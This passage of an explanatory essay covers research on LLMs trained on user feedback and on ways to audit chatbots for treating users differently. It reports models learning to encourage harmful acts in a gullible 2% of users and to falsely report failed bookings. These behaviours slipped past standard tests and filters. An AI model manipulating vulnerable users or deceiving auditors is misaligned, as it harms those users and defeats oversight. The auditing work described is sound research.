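In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that training can produce a policy of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards replies the users rated highly and away from those they rated poorly, until satisfaction stopped rising. In total, they used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

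In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues had most users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement of things such as drug use, theft or violence. The background notes for this minority suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and give everyone else appropriate advice. It treated two users differently even when their descriptions were almost identical except for their character. Targeting also emerged when the researchers left gullibility out of the notes, so the model could learn to use other cues.

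Standard tests often missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The test questions didn't include the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Reading a sample of real conversations might miss it too. If the model misbehaved with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no example about 13% of the time.

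Adding general safety data did little to stop the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. A model that reasons like this might well pass Anthropic's test of whether it would be uncomfortable disclosing its influence.

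### What a rule on single messages could have caught

Many of the outputs in Williams and colleagues' experiments were harmful or false. Encouraging someone to use drugs is wrong whatever other users are told, and a per-output rule applied to the actual conversations could have caught it. In the booking setting, the model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, which violates any rule against false statements. The experiments show that a model can learn to target people, but not that one learned to do so with true and balanced messages.

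Two of the results come closer to that. In the risky-choices setting, the model learned to leave out the negative consequences of choices such as taking up smoking, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is learned selective disclosure, although a rule requiring the model to present both sides would catch it.

The other result came when Williams and colleagues tried to clean up the training data by having another model remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from learning to lie about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Such a remark may contain nothing false. The judging model was worse at detecting this kind of steering than open encouragement of harm, so filtering single messages had pushed the training towards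 messages that the filter was more likely to miss.

However, the model that learned to subtly discourage bookings wasn't targeting particular users, because all the simulated users in that setting disliked hearing about errors. Where models did target users, the messages were harmful. None of the studies here tested whether a model would target users with true and balanced answers, which would require training it on feedback from varied users while letting it send only such answers.

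Another weakness is that the feedback was simulated. Williams and colleagues chose how the susceptible users would behave, and nobody knows how many real users reward harmful encouragement or how clearly they reveal that they would. Training on real people's ratings would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

### Newer models

Williams and colleagues got similar harmful behaviour from Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also from 2024. The closest later replication is *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), which trains chatbots to be empathetic. It uses a different training set-up and reports the same kind of targeting when the model can see what sort of user it is talking to. In the usual set-up for such chatbots, the model can't see that a user wants validation. In theory, a model that can't tell users apart learns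 whatever works best on average. The paper measures whether a chatbot endorses people who were in the wrong, which is a changed judgment and not a choice among true arguments.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on feedback from a similar mixture of simulated users. When 10% of the users were biased, the model became less honest on general tests. They didn't test whether it was more dishonest with biased users. The dishonesty was at least visible in tests that weren't aimed at those users, unlike the targeting in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting.

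Neither experiment shows what happens in training the largest commercial models, whose developers don't publish all the feedback they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that current methods may reward models for manipulating users. There is also pressure to personalize models more. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on each person's preferences instead of an average, and concedes that this would teach a model which arguments each user finds most convincing.

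## Whether a rule across users can be checked without banning useful personalization

A cross-user rule can allow useful personalization, such as replying in Polish or explaining the congestion charge more simply to a 12-year-old, if it lets answers depend on a few permitted attributes. But which attributes it should permit depends on the question. Whether Ana drives should affect the answer to "What will the charge cost me?", but it is less clear that her driving should affect the answer to "Is the charge a good idea?"

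Ana's asthma is a harder case. A rule that hid her asthma and her driving from the chatbot would stop the operator from sending her "air and cameras", but it would also stop the chatbot from mentioning air and cost because they matter most to her, as her friend did.

### Which differences to allow

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a good response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either approach is acceptable. To call a pair dependent, a labeller had to name the content that should differ. A regulator could use the same scheme, and with the agnostic label it would not have to settle every case. But Demir and colleagues call their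 labels contestable, and decided to release the pairs without their scoring criteria to avoid presenting their judgments as the truth.

Agreement may be easier to reach within one field. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that 91% of the answers to paired questions about patients should not differ. They also found a pooled bias rate of 26%.

A rule that allows too few differences between users also causes errors. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. The draft applies to men but not women, so a chatbot that told both the same thing would misinform one of them. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing such differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests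 that models may be able to recognize the differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Models did better when they identified the relevant differences before deciding.

### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest approach is to list pairs of profiles and require similar answers to both profiles in each pair. One pair might be two residents who are identical except that one has asthma. This rule is easy to test, but it doesn't cover pairs that nobody thought to list.

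In 2012 Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general condition, that a system should treat similar people similarly. It can be written as

D(π(· | p, q), π(· | p′, q)) ≤ d(p, p′).

Here d measures how different two users are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how different their chances of getting each message are. If D runs from 0 (the same chances) to 1 (no message in common), a regulator who set d at 0.2 for Ana and Ben would let the operator treat them differently at most 20% of the time. The operator gains 1.5 points on average when both get the same message and 5 when each gets the best one for its purpose, so its gain would average at most 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 points. The regulator could set a much larger d for the question about what the charge will cost each of them. But someone has to decide how similar each pair of users is for every kind of question, and Dwork and colleagues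 recognized finding such a measure as one of the hardest parts of their approach.

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) compare each user's feed with a baseline that reflects her own choices. On a social network, the baseline could be the latest posts from accounts she follows. The platform may add advertisements and suggested posts, but the resulting feed must stay close to the baseline in its likely effect on her decisions. They favor this approach partly because they expect US courts to strike down a single standard of acceptable content, and think a standard based on what users choose to see is more likely to survive.

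For a chatbot, the baseline could be the answer to the same question with an empty profile, or whatever the user requests, such as "always give me the main arguments on both sides". But users can choose poor baselines. Cen and colleagues concede that a user who enjoys conspiracy theories will have a baseline full of them, and recommend combining their approach with other rules. A baseline rule also involves no comparison between users, so if Ana and Ben choose different baselines, they may still get different versions of the same debate.

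| Form of the rule | What the inspector compares | What someone must decide first | If everyone gets the same slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed pairs | Answers for two profiles on the list | Which pairs to list | Passes |
| Similar users | Answers for any two profiles | How similar the two users are for each question | Passes |
| Chosen baseline | A user's answer and her baseline | What counts as the baseline | Fails if the baseline is neutral |

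### How Cen and Shah's audit works

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, worked out how to test a rule based on listed pairs. One example is a rule that medical advice on COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. The inspector needs only black-box access, which means she can give the platform's algorithm inputs and see its outputs, but not how it works.

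She starts by making up two users who differ only in their politics, so she doesn't need anyone's personal data. She runs the algorithm on both and gets two feeds, each with m items. A set of numbers describes each item, for example its position on a scale from left to right. Cen and Shah assume that the algorithm draws the items in a feed independently from a probability distribution with unknown parameters, written θ. The inspector estimates the parameters from each feed, which gives θ̃ for one user and θ̃′ for the other. The platform fails if

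(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε).

The left side is the squared gap between the two estimates, weighted by the Fisher information I, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from a feed. On the right, r is the number of parameters, ε is the rate of false alarms the inspector will accept, and χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) comes from a standard statistical table.

Suppose each feed has 50 items, the inspector scores each one for political slant, and the only unknown parameter is the average slant. The Fisher information is then 1 divided by the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the table gives 3.84, so the threshold is 2/50 × 3.84 = 0.154.

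| Measured gap in average slant | Variance within each feed | Squared gap divided by variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | Passes |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | Fails |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.09 | Passes |

The inspector repeats the test for every pair on her list. If she checks 20 pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests are independent, a platform that treats everyone alike has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. To keep the overall rate near 5%, she could lower the rate for each pair to 0.25%. But that raises the threshold to 0.366, so a gap of 0.6 with a variance of 1 would narrowly pass.

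### The most gullible user

The inspector examines feeds, but the aim is to protect people's decisions. Cen and Shah point out that, in this comparison, a user's profile can affect her decisions only through what the platform shows her. So if nobody can confidently tell two feeds apart, nobody can do so more confidently by looking at the decisions people make after reading them.

They also explain why the inspector should use the estimate with the least random error among those that are right on average. This estimate represents a hypothetical reader, whom they call the "most gullible user", who believes everything in the feed and has no other source of opinions. A stubborn reader would keep her existing view, and a sceptical one would learn less from each item. Under certain conditions on how people value their options, the most gullible user's decisions are the most sensitive to the feed.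 If two feeds would affect even her in much the same way, the inspector doesn't need to know how real users think.

The main theorem is narrower than this suggests. As feeds get longer, the false-alarm rate falls to ε or below. With one parameter, no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate is better at detecting a difference. With several parameters, the test is approximately the best. The theorem assumes that items are independent and come from one of a broad class of well-behaved distributions. Items are not independent if, for example, an editor avoids running the same story twice.

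A test with few false alarms can still miss many violations. With 50 items and a variance of 1, a platform whose true gap is 0.3 passes 68% of the time, and one whose true gap is 0.6 passes 15%. Longer feeds make gaps easier to detect. If the platform kept a gap of 0.3 for 30 days, the inspector could combine 1,500 items from each user and would almost certainly find it. The threshold therefore depends on how much material she collects, not on how large a gap would do harm.

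The guarantee also concerns one user's decisions, so it doesn't address the structural objection that an effect too small to detect in any one voter can still change the result of a vote. To address that, a regulator would have to decide how large an average effect to tolerate and then require samples big enough to detect an effect of that size.

### More variety, same slant

The last row of the slant table shows that a platform can pass by adding variety. The gap between the feeds is still 0.6, but the items in each feed vary so much that the gap is harder to detect. Cen and Shah welcome this because a platform that wants to keep showing conservatives somewhat more conservative material now has a reason to mix in some liberal material, and likewise to mix some conservative material into liberals' feeds.

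Suppose one feed has an average slant of −0.3 and the other +0.3, and the scores in each follow a bell curve. With a variance of 1, 38% of the items in the left-leaning feed lean right, compared with 62% in the right-leaning feed. With a variance of 4, the figures are 44% and 56%, so readers of the two feeds see more of the same debate. This helps with the worry that people will never hear the other side's arguments, like the residents of the estate on the ring road who don't hear the claim about cleaner air.

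But a sender can add variety without losing influence. Cen and Shah prove that a platform can pass the check without giving up any of what it wants if it has a rich enough supply of content and can make its feeds more varied without losing anything it values. Their result applies to any goal that meets these conditions, including an advertiser's. For example, if the goal is to shift opinion and opinion follows the average slant of a feed, the sender can pass by adding extreme items on both sides and keep the whole effect, but it loses some of the effect if readers trust a mixed feed less. Which case is more realistic depends on human psychology, which the proof doesn't address.

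A platform has less room to help a feed pass by increasing its variance when an inspector compares the feed with a baseline. If the inspector instead compares two users' feeds with each other, the platform can increase the variance of both. Cen and colleagues simulated feeds of 30 items and compared them with a baseline that had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Increasing a feed's variance slightly helped it pass with a somewhat different average, but only while its variance stayed close to the baseline's.

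### Stand-ins, test days and averages

After an attribute is removed from a profile, other details can still reveal it. If the inspector deletes Ana's asthma from her profile but leaves her question about inhalers and her purchase of an air purifier, the system can still infer that she has asthma. Cen and Shah suggest changing such details as well, but leave open how to construct the pairs. The system can still infer the attribute if the inspector changes too few details, but if she changes too many, the two users may differ in ways that justify different answers.

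An audit can also measure the wrong features of the content. Two articles can have the same topic and length but opposite slants, so a platform that recorded only topic and length would pass easily. Cen and Shah warn that a company could design the measures to make the rule ineffective, or adopt the audit voluntarily and choose pairs that make it easy to pass.

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that the most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms. They also point out that an uncooperative platform can comply only on the day of a test. They propose following many users over time, allowing each feed to depend on earlier ones, and adding up the platform's influence on all the users. This suits the worry about power over a whole population, but a total or average can hide serious mistreatment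 of a few people, such as the 2% of users that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. Cen and Shah chose to test individual pairs for that reason.

A developer could also submit one model for testing and run another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether the model behind a service behaves like the declared one. The method accounts for providers that send only some requests to a substitute, perhaps depending on the prompt or the user's earlier requests. It requires full access to a reference copy of the declared model, which a regulator would have to obtain from the developer.

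### Comparing free text

An inspector can score each item in a social media feed, but a chatbot's answer is a single piece of text, and researchers have no agreed measure of how different two texts are in the ways that matter here. Two answers can share most of their wording even though one leaves out the cost to drivers, or they can make the same points in almost entirely different words.

When a topic has a known list of arguments, like the six about the congestion charge, the inspector could ask the chatbot about it repeatedly under two profiles and count how often each argument appears. If the chatbot mentions the cost to drivers 50% of the time for one profile and 60% for the other, about 390 answers per profile would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This wouldn't be expensive, but somebody would have to draw up a list of arguments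 for each topic.

For other topics, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) offer a general test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They collect many answers to each version of a prompt and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They then test whether answers to the two versions differ by more than the model's ordinary randomness would explain. The method works on any model, needs only black-box access, and also estimates the size of the difference. It can't show whether the difference is welcome, such as simpler language for a child.

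Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, used human judgment instead. They took answers that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave to 186 questions about the 2024 US presidential election. Some prompts began with a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat." For each of 72 comparisons between two versions of the prompts, people rated 40 pairs of answers for similarity in "deep meaning", which covers facts, tone, emphasis and framing but not superficial wording. In total, 5,760 participants gave 14,400 ratings.

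To reduce the number of human ratings needed, Emmenegger and colleagues combined them with similarity scores from a language model. For example, if the model's scores average 0.80 over all 186 pairs and 0.78 over the 40 that people also rated, and the human scores for those 40 average 0.70, the estimate for all 186 is 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.72. The human ratings correct the model's tendency to score too high, and the model's scores correct for the 40 pairs being slightly unrepresentative. The researchers also used the other comparisons to learn how the model's scores relate to human ones, which made the estimates more precise. They leave open how similar two answers have to be, which they regard as a question of values whose answer will vary by setting.

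Demir and colleagues ran into the measurement problem when they tried to train a model to treat people alike. Training a small language model in the ordinary way, to score higher on a reward model (software that rates answers), made its answers differ more by race and gender. This happened partly because the reward model rated the same answer differently depending on whom the prompt described. Their best method swapped words such as "he" and "she" so that the reward model rated both answers as if they were for the same person.

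They also tried making the model's word-by-word predictions match across the two prompts. That worked well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted remarks about the person's race or gender, and the two answers diverged. An inspector who relied on multiple-choice questions would have overestimated how well the training worked.

The trained models were about as helpful as the one with ordinary training, and they answered just as well when the answer should depend on demographic information. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to treat users the same on some questions and personalize its answers to others. But the differences still grew under every method, only more slowly, and the experiments covered two races and two genders, not politics, health or anything else a campaign might use.

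### What a certificate could guarantee

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for writing statistical certificates for language models. The user defines a large set of prompts and how likely each one is. The program then draws prompts at random, has the model answer them, counts the acceptable answers and calculates a range that contains the true rate of acceptable answers with, for example, 95% confidence. Earlier work used such certificates to test whether models answer without bias when only a person's group changes.

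Suppose an inspector draws 500 pairs of users and questions and finds no forbidden differences. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of 0 to 0.74% for the true rate of violations. If the service answered ten million similar questions a day, up to 74,000 of the answers could still break the rule. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts the inspector defined, the version of the model she tested and the method she used to spot violations. It doesn't cover users who ask about the charge in ways she didn't include.

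Conversations are even harder to check, because what a user says next depends on the last answer. With three likely replies at each of nine points, a conversation could go 3⁹ = 19,683 ways. Chaudhary and colleagues show how to express one approach in Lumos, which links questions with related meanings in a network and follows random paths through it to produce conversations that stay on topic. But real users react to what they have just read, and two users who start with the same question may soon ask different ones because the chatbot gave them different first answers. The inspector then has to decide whether to compare the later answers they receive at all.

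Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare violations. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) instead repeatedly rewrites paired questions to bring out as much bias as possible in a model. People then check the worst cases. Such a search can show that a system breaks a rule, but it can't show how often, because the questions aren't typical. An inspector should use a search to find violations and a random sample to estimate how common they are.

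### Checking the choice separately from the wording

For ordinary software, an inspector can sometimes get a proof. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) presents a tool that automatically proves some properties that compare several runs of a program, even when the program makes arbitrary choices. The tool ran in a few seconds on the paper's short examples. But according to Chaudhary and colleagues, methods that examine the inside of a neural network don't scale to modern language models, and outsiders usually lack the access these methods need.

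An operator could make its chatbot easier to check by separating the choice of arguments from the wording. A short conventional program would choose arguments from a public list, using only the topic and the permitted attributes. A language model would then put them into Polish or simpler words. The inspector could check in the program that a user's asthma can't affect the choice, and a per-output rule could require each answer to contain the chosen arguments and no others. The model could still describe cleaner air vividly and number-plate cameras dully, so she would need to sample the wording too. The design also works only for topics with a list, so it suits a ballot measure better than general conversation.

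And it would still prevent Ana's chatbot from acting as her friend did, unless asthma and driving were permitted attributes. If they were, the inspector could vary the operator's goal instead of the user's profile. Using Ana's profile, she would ask the same question three times, with the system instructed once to favour the charge, once to oppose it and once to do neither. The friend's choice, "air and cost", would stay the same because it depends only on what matters to Ana. The operator's would change from "air and cameras" to "schools and cost". A rule requiring the same arguments whatever the operator wanted would allow a great deal of personalization but forbid the operator to use it for persuasion.

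Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested customer-service models with and without a hidden instruction to sell. The test works when the goal is an instruction that the inspector can see and change. If the operator has trained its preference into the model instead, the inspector has to go back to comparing users with each other or with a baseline.
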